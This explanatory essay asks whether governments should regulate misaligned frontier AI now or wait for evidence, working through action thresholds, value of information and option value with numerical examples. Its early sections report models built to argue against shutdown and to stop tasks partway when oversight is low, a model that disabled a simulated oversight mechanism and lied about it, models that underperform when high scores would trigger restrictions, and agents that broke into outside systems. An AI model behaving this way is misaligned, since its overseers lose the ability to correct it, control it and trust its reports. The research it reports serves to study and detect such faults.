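# Regulating misaligned AI now or later: the value of information and the option value of waiting

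## The choice between regulating now and waiting for evidence

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Much misalignment is trivial, but some researchers fear that future systems will be both misaligned and capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments have to decide how to respond before anyone can confirm or rule out that possibility. They can impose binding rules on developers now, or wait while researchers gather evidence and decide later with better information. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, bears on this choice, as does real-options theory, which economists developed to value investments that a firm cannot undo.

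The rules at issue concern frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses the term for the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take very large amounts of data and computing power to build and serve as the base for many different applications.

### Why early evidence of misalignment is ambiguous

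Developers train a frontier model rather than programming its behaviour line by line. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well on some measure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes two ways in which training can produce misalignment. First, the measure may be a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Second, the model may generalise wrongly from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

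The worry behind regulating misaligned AI is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. For that to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them with enough access to do damage. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

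Researchers cannot easily study a kind of misalignment that may not exist yet, so they create small versions of it by deliberately training models to misbehave. These models are called model organisms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five made from Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One produces arguments against shutting down or replacing an AI system and presents them as practical concerns. Another stops after completing between 25 and 60 per cent of a list of tasks. Each fault appears only when the model's instructions describe a setting with little oversight, and each faulty model has a well-behaved twin trained on the same user prompts with proper answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same approach, with small datasets that induce clear, controlled faults, instead of measuring misalignment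 that had arisen by itself. One of those faults is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour far outside that task.

Model organisms are good for checking whether a detection method works, because the researchers know which model has the fault. They are much weaker evidence of how often the fault arises in ordinary training, which is what a legislator would want to know. If a model argues against shutdown because someone trained it to, that shows only that the fault is possible, and perhaps how hard it is to find. A similar doubt applies to experiments in which the prompt largely drives the behavior. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted it, produced false statements about what it had done. Readers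 could reasonably take this as a warning or as a model following an extreme instruction.

Reassuring results are no easier to interpret. Leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, according to Bengio and colleagues, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. A clean test result could therefore come from a harmless model or from a harmful one that behaves differently under test. Evidence helps decide between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, so much of the laboratory evidence is only weak evidence for or against misalignment. A different kind of evidence came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over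 AI Agent Escapes*.

Governments are uncertain about some things that developers already know, such as which safety problems came up during development and how models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this information never leaves the company. A government can get it by requiring developers to disclose it, without waiting years for research.

### The evidence dilemma and its two errors

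Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. They write that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". They make no policy recommendation.

The first half of that formulation combines a complaint about what a rule contains ("ineffective") with one about how long it lasts ("entrenching"). Some current rules, for instance, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and developers have since found ways to improve a model by spending more computation when it answers. A threshold that misses models it was meant to cover for this reason does little harm if the legislature can fix it next year, but much more harm if nobody can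 get rid of it.

The choice between regulating now and waiting can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the world is in one of two states. In the dangerous state, future AI systems are misaligned badly enough to cause catastrophe without regulation, and in the safe state they are not. Reality has more gradations, but two states are enough to show the structure of the choice.

| | Dangerous state | Safe state |
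|---|---|---|
| The government regulates | Society pays for the rule and, if the rule works, avoids the catastrophe | Error: society pays for a rule against a danger that is not there |
| The government does not regulate | Error: no rule stands against a danger that is there | Society pays nothing and suffers no catastrophe |

An unnecessary rule does harm mainly by delaying or preventing benefits. Bommasani and colleagues list medicine, agriculture and clean technology among the fields where frontier AI could bring large gains. Failing to adopt a necessary rule can allow harm that they describe as "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible", though they note that experts disagree on how probable it is. If the evidence stays the same, a government that becomes more willing to regulate is less likely to miss a necessary rule but more likely to impose an unnecessary one. Better evidence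 can make both errors less likely, which is the main reason to wait.

A government may also find it harder to recognize an unnecessary rule than a missing one. The harm from a missing rule is visible, though only once it is too late to prevent. But when a government imposes a costly rule and no catastrophe follows, officials may be unable to tell whether the rule prevented one or none was coming. They could keep an unnecessary rule for years because they believe it worked.

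When to regulate depends on more than whether an unnecessary rule or a catastrophe would be the worse error, though that matters a great deal and much of the public argument is about it. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than an unnecessary rule could still sensibly wait a year, if by then it would be clear whether the rule was needed and nothing irreversible could happen in the meantime. If nothing would be learned from a year's study, a person who dreads overregulation has little reason to ask for one and should argue against the rule outright.

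### Two delays that share a name

"Waiting for evidence" can mean two different policies. A government can postpone restrictions while companies go on deploying their systems. Or society can postpone deployment, with companies holding back their most capable systems or releasing them more slowly while researchers investigate.

Advocates of both policies appeal to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, but they want to keep different choices open. Those who would postpone regulation think legislation is hard to reverse, and they want to remain free to regulate differently later or not at all. Those who would postpone deployment want to be able to decide against it, because they think it is hard to undo.

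Each side can find support in the literature. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on the history of the internet, that early choices "can create enduring path dependencies". Opponents of early rules can cite this warning, but it covers early choices in technical design as well as in governance, so it also applies if the technology is left unregulated. Bengio and colleagues give the clearest case for early rules, which is that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download.

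Delaying regulation exposes people to any harm that occurs in the meantime, while delaying deployment forgoes benefits and any evidence that only real use can supply. An argument for one delay may therefore be an argument against the other. Option value supports neither delay until someone has shown whether regulation or deployment is harder to reverse.

A legislature can postpone regulation by doing nothing, but it will usually need a rule to postpone deployment, because a company that holds back a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Bengio and colleagues count this pressure among the market failures in AI safety. So those calling for regulation now and those calling for patience may both want time to learn, but they disagree about whether deployment or regulation should wait.

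A law can also require developers to produce evidence without delaying deployment. Most existing AI law works this way.

### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, binding law on frontier models mostly requires developers to disclose information and undergo audits. The United States has no federal statute on frontier safety. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls on the capabilities and alignment of their models, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The signatories have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in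 place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Several states have gone further. Tam's survey of the emerging requirements, *United States*, lists a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; a New York law that takes effect in January 2027; and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, though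 it has confirmed only requests for information.

This may change, probably slowly. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to widen incident reporting and add new audit requirements in one leading bill, the FRONTIER Act. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the presidential veto, the Senate filibuster and divisions among Democrats as reasons many proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. The administration is also gathering information. A Super Intelligence Force that the president announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

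In effect, the United States has mostly postponed the rule and let deployment continue while state laws and voluntary audits generate some evidence. It is uncertain how well reporting duties produce such evidence. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. She said officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits what they can report.

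### What the answer depends on

Whether a government should act now or wait depends on four quantities. People who agree on how likely the danger is can still disagree about any of them.

1. What better evidence would be worth. If no result that researchers might plausibly obtain would change the government's decision, the evidence is worth nothing to that decision, however much it adds to science.
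2. How much evidence the delay would actually bring. Another two years of tests that models can identify as tests might leave a legislature about where it started.
3. What becomes irreversible in the meantime. Published weights are the plainest example. Harm that has already happened is another, and so, perhaps, is the reliance of hospitals or power grids on systems that nobody can readily switch off.
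4. What a rule costs to make and to unmake. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio and colleagues observe, so a government that starts drafting only when the evidence is clear will wait a good deal longer for protection. If repeal is just as slow, a mistaken early rule will go on costing money for years after everyone knows it was a mistake.

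## What evidence is worth to a regulator

Decision analysts define the value of information as the difference between how well a decision-maker can expect to do with a piece of evidence and without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Schlaifer from 1959 for the simplest version, which assumes neutrality towards risk, so an even chance of losing 20 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. This version also works for a cautious government if its figures for losses already reflect how much it minds each outcome. Free evidence can't have negative value, since the decision-maker can always ignore it.

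### The action threshold

In an invented example, a regulator thinks it 20 per cent likely that coming AI systems are in the dangerous state. In that state, without a rule, a catastrophe would do harm of 100. The rule costs 10 in either state and prevents the harm completely. The unit is arbitrary because only the ratios between the numbers matter.

With the rule, society loses 10 for certain. Without it, society has a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, or 20 on average. So the regulator should impose the rule, even though the systems are probably safe.

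More generally, let *p* be the probability of the dangerous state, *C* the cost of the rule and *H* the harm that the rule averts. Regulating loses *C* and not regulating loses *p* × *H* on average, so regulating is better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*H*, the action threshold. In the example, the threshold is 10/100, or 10 per cent.

*H* is the harm the rule would avert, which may be much less than the harm AI could do. If the rule stopped only half of the catastrophe, it would avert 50, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, and this regulator would be indifferent. Two people who agree that the danger is 20 per cent likely can therefore disagree about the rule because one doubts it would work.

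### Perfect information

Suppose the regulator could ask a clairvoyant, which *Value of Information* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006) defines as an expert who is never wrong, which state holds. If the answer is "dangerous", the regulator imposes the rule and loses 10. If the answer is "safe", the regulator does nothing and loses nothing. The answer is "dangerous" 20 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 2. Without the clairvoyant the average loss was 10, so perfect information is worth 8.

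All of that 8 comes from the safe state. This regulator was going to regulate anyway, so they gain from learning the truth only if it lets them drop an unnecessary rule. A regulator who began with a 5 per cent probability of danger would not have regulated, so they would gain only from learning that the danger was real. That would save them 90 (the harm of 100 less the cost of the rule) 5 per cent of the time, so perfect information is worth 4.5 to them.

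In an MIT lecture, de Neufville presents the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the value of any study. He adds that calculating the exact value of imperfect information is an interesting exercise but not very valuable in practice. For AI regulation the calculation is worth doing, because the upper bound can be high even when every available study is worth nothing.

### A study that makes mistakes

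The regulator now has a study instead of the clairvoyant, and the study gives one of two results, alarm or quiet. It gives an alarm with probability 0.8 in the dangerous state and a false alarm with probability 0.2 in the safe state. Of 100 regulators in this position, 20 would face dangerous systems and 80 would face safe ones.

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Probability of danger given the result |
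|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| Quiet | 4 | 64 | 68 | 5.9% |

The probability of danger is 50 per cent after an alarm and 5.9 per cent after a quiet result. The threshold for regulating is 10 per cent, so the regulator imposes the rule only after an alarm. The 32 regulators with an alarm each lose 10. Among the 68 with a quiet result, the 4 who face dangerous systems each lose 100. The total loss is 720, an average of 7.2 each. Without the study, they would all have regulated and lost 10 each, so the study is worth 2.8 to each regulator.

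The evidence could have been worth much more if it had missed fewer dangers. The quiet result spares 64 regulators an unnecessary rule, which saves 6.4 on average. But it also leads 4 regulators to drop a rule they needed, at an extra loss of 90 each, which reduces the average saving by 3.6.

A less sensitive study can be worth nothing. Suppose it gives an alarm in only half of the dangerous cases, as might happen if some dangerous systems can tell they are being tested and behave well. Then 10 of the 74 quiet results come from dangerous systems, so a quiet result leaves the probability of danger at 13.5 per cent, which is still above the threshold. The regulator would impose the rule whatever the result, so there is no point in waiting for it, even though perfect information is still worth 8.

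In this case, the study moves the regulator's belief from 20 per cent to either 13.5 or 38.5 per cent, and neither figure crosses the threshold. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.2, the study is useful to the regulator only if it catches more than about 64 per cent of dangerous cases.

### Higher stakes and different starting points

Evidence can be worth less when more is at stake. If the harm in the example is 200 instead of 100, the action threshold falls to 5 per cent. A quiet result from the original study, which catches 80 per cent of dangerous cases, still leaves a 5.9 per cent chance of danger. The regulator therefore acts whatever the result, and the study's value drops from 2.8 to zero.

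Perfect information is worth 8 at either level of harm, because a regulator who would regulate without it can only use it to save the cost of the rule. The greater harm does raise the standard that reassuring evidence has to meet. A study that caught a little over 83 per cent of dangerous cases would meet it. The argument that the stakes are too high to wait for research may therefore hold only for the research on offer.

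The value of the study also depends on what the regulator believed beforehand. The table keeps the harm at 100 and the rule's cost at 10, and changes only the starting probability.

| Probability of danger beforehand | After an alarm | After quiet | Choice without the study | Value of the study | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | Do not regulate | 0 | 0.9 |
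| 5% | 17.4% | 1.3% | Do not regulate | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | Either | 5.4 | 9 |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | Regulate | 2.8 | 8 |
| 40% | 72.7% | 14.3% | Regulate | 0 | 6 |

The study is most valuable to someone who starts at the threshold and so is undecided about what to do. Its value falls on either side of the threshold and reaches zero at about 2.7 and 31 per cent.

Those limits are easiest to derive from odds. An alarm is four times as likely in the dangerous state as in the safe one, so it multiplies the odds of danger by four. A quiet result divides them by four. The 10 per cent threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. An alarm can raise a person's estimate above the threshold only if they started above 1 to 36, which is 2.7 per cent. A quiet result can lower it below the threshold only if they started below 4 to 9, which is 31 per cent.

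So a sceptic at 1 per cent and a very worried person at 40 per cent will both ignore the study. An alarming result would not worry the sceptic enough to favour regulating now, and a quiet result would not reassure the worried person enough to favour waiting. Each may suspect the other of closing their mind to evidence, but neither is being irrational, given where they started.

Better studies could sway both the sceptic and the worried person, but each needs a different improvement. The sceptic needs an alarm that is at least 11 times as likely in the dangerous state as in the safe one. If the study still catches 80 per cent of dangers, its false-alarm rate has to fall from 20 per cent to about 7. The worried person needs a quiet result that is at least six times as likely in the safe state as in the dangerous one, so the study can miss no more than about 13 per cent of dangers. Either improvement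 alone would do little to sway the other person.

A second study of the same kind could also change either person's mind, although neither study could do so alone. Two alarms would take the sceptic from 1 per cent to about 14, and two quiet results would take the worried person from 40 per cent to 4. This works only if the two studies' errors are independent. If a dangerous system passes the first test because it recognises that it is being tested, it will probably pass the second too, so a second quiet result would add little.

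### When nobody can supply the probabilities

These calculations all start from a probability of danger, and an obvious objection is that nobody has one. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, responds to the fullest version of this objection he finds, which comes from the computer scientists at AI Snake Oil. By his account, they argue that extinction through AI would be so unlike any earlier event that history offers no guide to its probability, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

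Tokson replies that forecasters can separately estimate how likely it is that someone builds AI far more capable than people, that such a system is misaligned, and that a less capable species does not survive the encounter. Each of these has some precedent, such as the failures of existing AI systems or the extinctions that invasive species have caused. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of the overall risk.

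This answers the claim that estimates come from nowhere, but the result is very imprecise. If each of three parts could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, their product could be anywhere from 0.8 to 51 per cent. Surveys of experts have a similar weakness. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the exact question.

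Break-even analysis requires less information. The Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) includes it among the methods for judging AI rules whose costs and benefits are too uncertain for standard cost-benefit analysis. The analyst calculates how high the probability would have to be for the rule's expected benefits to cover its costs. This break-even probability is the same as the action threshold, so officials have to judge only whether the true probability is above or below it. If one adviser in the example estimates 15 per cent and another 60, the regulator can impose the rule without deciding between them, since both estimates are above the 10 per cent threshold.

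A calculation in Jones's paper works as a break-even test for AI, although it concerns public spending rather than a rule. In his main case, AI brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. He also gives an approximate condition for when the best amount is zero. With his other assumptions unchanged, it implies that spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a third of 1 per cent. People who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent can therefore agree that some spending is worthwhile, even if they would choose very different amounts.

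One limit of the method is that it moves the uncertainty from the probability to the cost of the rule and the harm it averts. Estimates of harm may be easier to improve than estimates of cost. Carpenter, in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he thinks AI disasters could be priced too. Forgone benefits may be harder to price, and how much harm a rule averts depends on whether it works. If the cost could be anything from 5 to 20 and the averted harm anything from 50 to 200, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 2.5 to 40 per cent, and most of the advisers a government is likely to consult would give estimates within that range.

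Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for AI risk, the effectiveness of spending to reduce it and the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. He assumed the figures for effectiveness and has no data on what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve. A regulator should therefore care about evidence on whether a rule would work as well as evidence on whether the systems are dangerous, since either could change the decision.

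Break-even analysis also compares a rule with no rule at a single moment. The regulator at 20 per cent passes the test comfortably, yet would still gain 2.8 by seeing a free study first. Passing the test shows that the rule is better than never regulating, but not that it is better than deciding later. Gibson and Tang recommend leaning towards caution for AI, but they also treat regulation as an investment that governments can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in, and that flexibility has option value.

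When a technology carries a real risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, Tokson favours maximin, which requires no precise probabilities. Under maximin, the regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of 10 with regulation and a loss of 100 without it, so maximin means regulating.

But maximin favours the rule just as strongly when the chance of catastrophe is one in a million as when it is 20 per cent. No study could change that unless it ruled the danger out completely, so maximin makes nearly all research worthless to the decision. Tokson avoids the most extreme cases by applying maximin only when the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", but deciding what counts as trivial reintroduces a rough probability and a threshold. Maximin also depends on which worst outcomes people think of. Someone who believes advanced AI could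 cure most cancers will say that a strict rule has a terrible worst outcome too. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that different interest groups champion each principle in AI debates, and asks whether the two are compatible. A break-even calculation at least requires both groups to measure their worst outcomes on the same scale.

### When the loss is extinction

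A harm of 100 is a low value for human extinction. If the harm is infinite, the action threshold is zero, so the regulator should impose any rule that might help, however small the danger, and a study that leaves any doubt has no value. Many people conclude from this that expected values are the wrong tool for decisions about extinction.

Climate economics has a mathematical version of this worry. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that when people are unsure of a system's basic structure, even correct learning from data leaves them with "fat tails", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the average loss is infinite.

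The example's 20 per cent chance of danger could instead cover catastrophes of different sizes: 10 per cent for a harm of 100, 5 per cent for a harm of 300, 2.5 per cent for a harm of 900, with each further step halving the chance and tripling the harm. The first three steps add 10, 15 and 22.5 to the average loss, and each later step adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. A quiet result that cut all of these chances by 70 per cent would leave the total infinite, so the regulator would still impose the rule.

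Pindyck replied in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that the infinity comes from an assumption about people's preferences. In the standard model, the value of a little more consumption rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Pindyck thinks this makes little sense. If that value is capped, the infinity disappears even with fat tails, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

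Weitzman had considered this kind of repair and argued that cutting off the extreme outcomes does not fix the calculation, because the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst makes the cut. The stretched example at least partly supports him. If no catastrophe can do more harm than 900, the average loss without a rule is 70. Raising that limit to 8,100 more than doubles the average loss, to 182.5, and nobody knows which limit is right.

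For a regulator the damage is smaller than that suggests. The rule costs 10, so it passes easily with either limit. But a study has to be better before a quiet result can justify dropping the rule. If the false-alarm rate stays at 20 per cent and the study is equally reliable for catastrophes of every size, it has to catch about 91 per cent of dangerous cases with the lower limit and about 96 per cent with the higher one, compared with 64 per cent when the harm was 100. Both standards are demanding, but neither requires a study to catch every dangerous case, and evidence that met them would have value.

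Very large losses can also make it impossible to rank the options by expected loss. If the expected loss without a rule is infinite, and the rule has even a tiny chance of making extinction more likely, perhaps by pushing development towards less careful companies, then the expected loss with the rule is infinite too. In a related problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, someone hands over their wallet because a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minuscule probability seems to justify it. Broughel, a sceptic of AI regulation, warns against this reasoning in a paper on the US Department of Justice's website. The warning applies strongly to anyone who would regulate however small the probability, but much less to someone who thinks the danger is 5 or 10 per cent likely, since people insure themselves against much smaller chances.

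Expected values can also give finite answers about extinction itself. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer is an action threshold for refusing the technology. By refusing, society gives up the extra growth but averts the risk of everyone losing the rest of their lives. Jones treats that loss as large but finite, valuing a year of an average American's life at six times what that person consumes in a year.

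The threshold depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to people's welfare. Economists describe this with a number called gamma. The higher gamma is, the less a rich person gains from becoming richer. Jones also considers AI that halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model.

| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
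|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When gamma is above 1, wealth cannot raise welfare past a certain ceiling. With gamma at 2, Jones finds that even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only about 7 per cent. But Jones describes longer lives as being "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how long people can expect to live, so the value of longer lives does not fade as people get richer.

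Two people could accept Jones's model, agree that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI, because one expects it to cure diseases and the other expects it only to make people richer. More research on misalignment would not settle that disagreement unless it greatly changed their estimate of the risk.

Giving more weight to the future widens the range further. Jones tries a case in which society barely discounts future lives, AI brings infinite consumption at once and gamma is 2. The acceptable risk falls to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged, and rises to 91 per cent if it halves them. The 91 per cent figure is a reason to doubt the model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that Jones leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues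 options that risk it. Jones concedes a similar point, that his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that many people would consider the first worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

He nevertheless said in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school that even a 1 per cent risk would justify economically large measures. This is compatible with accepting some risk, because a society may be right both to go ahead with a technology that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, if the benefits are big enough, and to spend heavily on reducing that chance.

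In the model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society has to accept or refuse AI once and for all, with whatever it knows at the start. Jones mentions in his conclusion another choice that the model leaves out. Investment in safety might lower the risk, so it could be best to delay using the technology until the risk has fallen.

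## Option value when a decision can be postponed

A government that delays regulation can still act later, perhaps with better information, unless it is too late by then. Economists began to put a value on this kind of delay in the 1970s, in work on conservation.

### From forests to factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs should change the case for it. In the same year, Claude Henry published an article on what he called the "irreversibility effect". Both papers dealt with irreversible development.

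The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what farms would yield but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information. If the government waits until it learns the forest's value, clearing it yields 140, while preserving it yields 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary. A government that waits can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. Committing today to preserving the forest forever yields only 60 in the bad case, and clearing it today rules out the 320.

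A conventional cost-benefit study would compare the average value of clearing the forest with the average value of preserving it. It would leave out the value of choosing later, and so make clearing look better than it is.

Arrow and Fisher concluded that uncertainty can reduce the net benefits of an irreversible activity, such as clearing a forest, and that good policy will then generally restrict it somewhat. The government should still clear the forest if the reduced net benefit is positive, even though it can't get the forest back.

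A similar idea developed separately in finance and reached a wide audience through *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out their basic example. A firm can build a factory that will make one widget per period forever. After the first period, the price of widgets will rise or fall, then stay at its new level. A firm that waits can see the new price before deciding whether to build. The opportunity to build resembles a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds now gives up the choice to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as a cost of building.

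### Traeger's decision rule

Fisher argued that the environmental and financial concepts of option value were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that they were not, and Traeger (2013) explains the difference with a two-period model in *What's the Option?*.

In the first period someone either carries out a project, which Traeger writes as 1, or holds off, which he writes as 0. Nobody can undo the project. The uncertainty clears up between the two periods. Call the expected value of carrying out the project now *V*(1). The value of holding off depends on what can happen next, so it comes in three versions:

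- *V*ⁿ(0), if the choice is now or never.
- *V*ᵖ(0), if the decision-maker can carry out the project later but expects to learn nothing in between.
- *V*ˡ(0), if the decision-maker can carry it out later and will learn the truth first.

Traeger builds four quantities from these.

| Quantity | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | *V*(1) − *V*ⁿ(0) | The gain from acting now instead of never |
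| Simple option value | *V*ᵖ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0) | The value of being able to act later, without learning anything |
| Quasi-option value | *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0) | The value of learning for someone who has already postponed the project |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | The larger of *V*(1) and *V*ˡ(0), minus the larger of *V*(1) and *V*ⁿ(0) | The net gain from being free to postpone |

Acting now is best if *V*(1) is greater than *V*ˡ(0). Subtracting *V*ⁿ(0) from both sides gives Traeger's rule, which is to act now only if the net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value.

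In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing, so carrying it out now gains 1 on average. He discounts later gains, so a gain of 1 in the second period is worth β today, with β below 1. Someone who postpones the project and learns nothing therefore expects a gain worth β, which is the simple option value. Someone who learns the payoff before deciding will go ahead only if it is 4, so they gain 3 half the time, which is worth 1.5β. The extra 0.5β from learning is the quasi-option value. Postponing is better if 1.5β is more than 1, which means β is above two-thirds.

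If the good payoff is 2 instead of 4, the project gains nothing on average, whether it starts now or later. The simple option value is then zero, and learning is the only reason to wait. In this special case, the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are equal.

The quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value usually differ because the quasi-option value assumes that the decision is postponed, so it can be large even when postponing is a mistake. In that case the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because the decision-maker is free not to postpone. Fisher made the two values match by changing the baseline. Dixit and Pindyck compare the option to postpone with a choice between acting now and never acting, while in Fisher's baseline the decision-maker could also act later, but without new information.

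Traeger's simple option value shows that postponing a decision can bring a benefit even if the decision-maker learns nothing by it. For example, a government that delays a costly rule saves money in the meantime. This is an exception to Fisher's claim, also made in the OECD chapter, that postponing gains nothing without learning.

### Adding a delay to the example

The regulator in the invented example still thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that coming AI systems are dangerous, but the study now takes time. The rule costs society 10 in total, 2 during the delay and 8 afterwards.

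Waiting also brings a new risk. If the systems are dangerous and no rule is in force during the delay, there is a probability *q*, called the lock-in probability, that nobody can prevent the harm when the delay ends. The regulator can't see whether lock-in has happened, so they decide based on the study alone.

The regulator has three policies to choose from.

A permanent rule now costs 10 and prevents the harm.

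The regulator can wait and impose the rule only after an alarm. Of 100 regulators who do this, 32 get an alarm and lose 8 each by imposing the rule, a total of 256. Another 4 get a quiet result although their systems are dangerous, and lose 400 between them. Of the 32 alarms, 16 involve dangerous systems, and a share *q* of these 16 come too late, which adds 1,600*q* to the total loss. The average loss per regulator is 6.56 + 16*q*.

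A provisional rule takes effect now, and the regulator drops it after a quiet result. All 100 regulators lose 2 each during the delay. The 32 with an alarm keep the rule and lose 8 more each, and the 4 with a false reassurance again lose 400 in total. The average loss is 8.56 for any value of *q*, because the rule is in force while lock-in could happen.

| Lock-in probability *q* | Permanent rule now | Wait, then decide | Provisional rule | Lowest loss |
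|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.56 | 8.56 | Wait |
| 5% | 10 | 7.36 | 8.56 | Wait |
| 12.5% | 10 | 8.56 | 8.56 | Wait or provisional rule |
| 20% | 10 | 9.76 | 8.56 | Provisional rule |
| 30% | 10 | 11.36 | 8.56 | Provisional rule |
| 50% | 10 | 14.56 | 8.56 | Provisional rule |

Waiting beats the provisional rule only if *q* is below 2/16, or 12.5 per cent. The provisional rule costs an extra 2 and protects against lock-in in the 16 per cent of cases where the systems are dangerous and the study detects it. It does not help in the dangerous cases that the study misses, because the regulator then drops the rule.

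Waiting is better than the permanent rule if *q* is below 21.5 per cent. If *q* is 17 per cent, for example, a legislature choosing only between a permanent rule and no rule is right to wait, but a provisional rule would be better than either.

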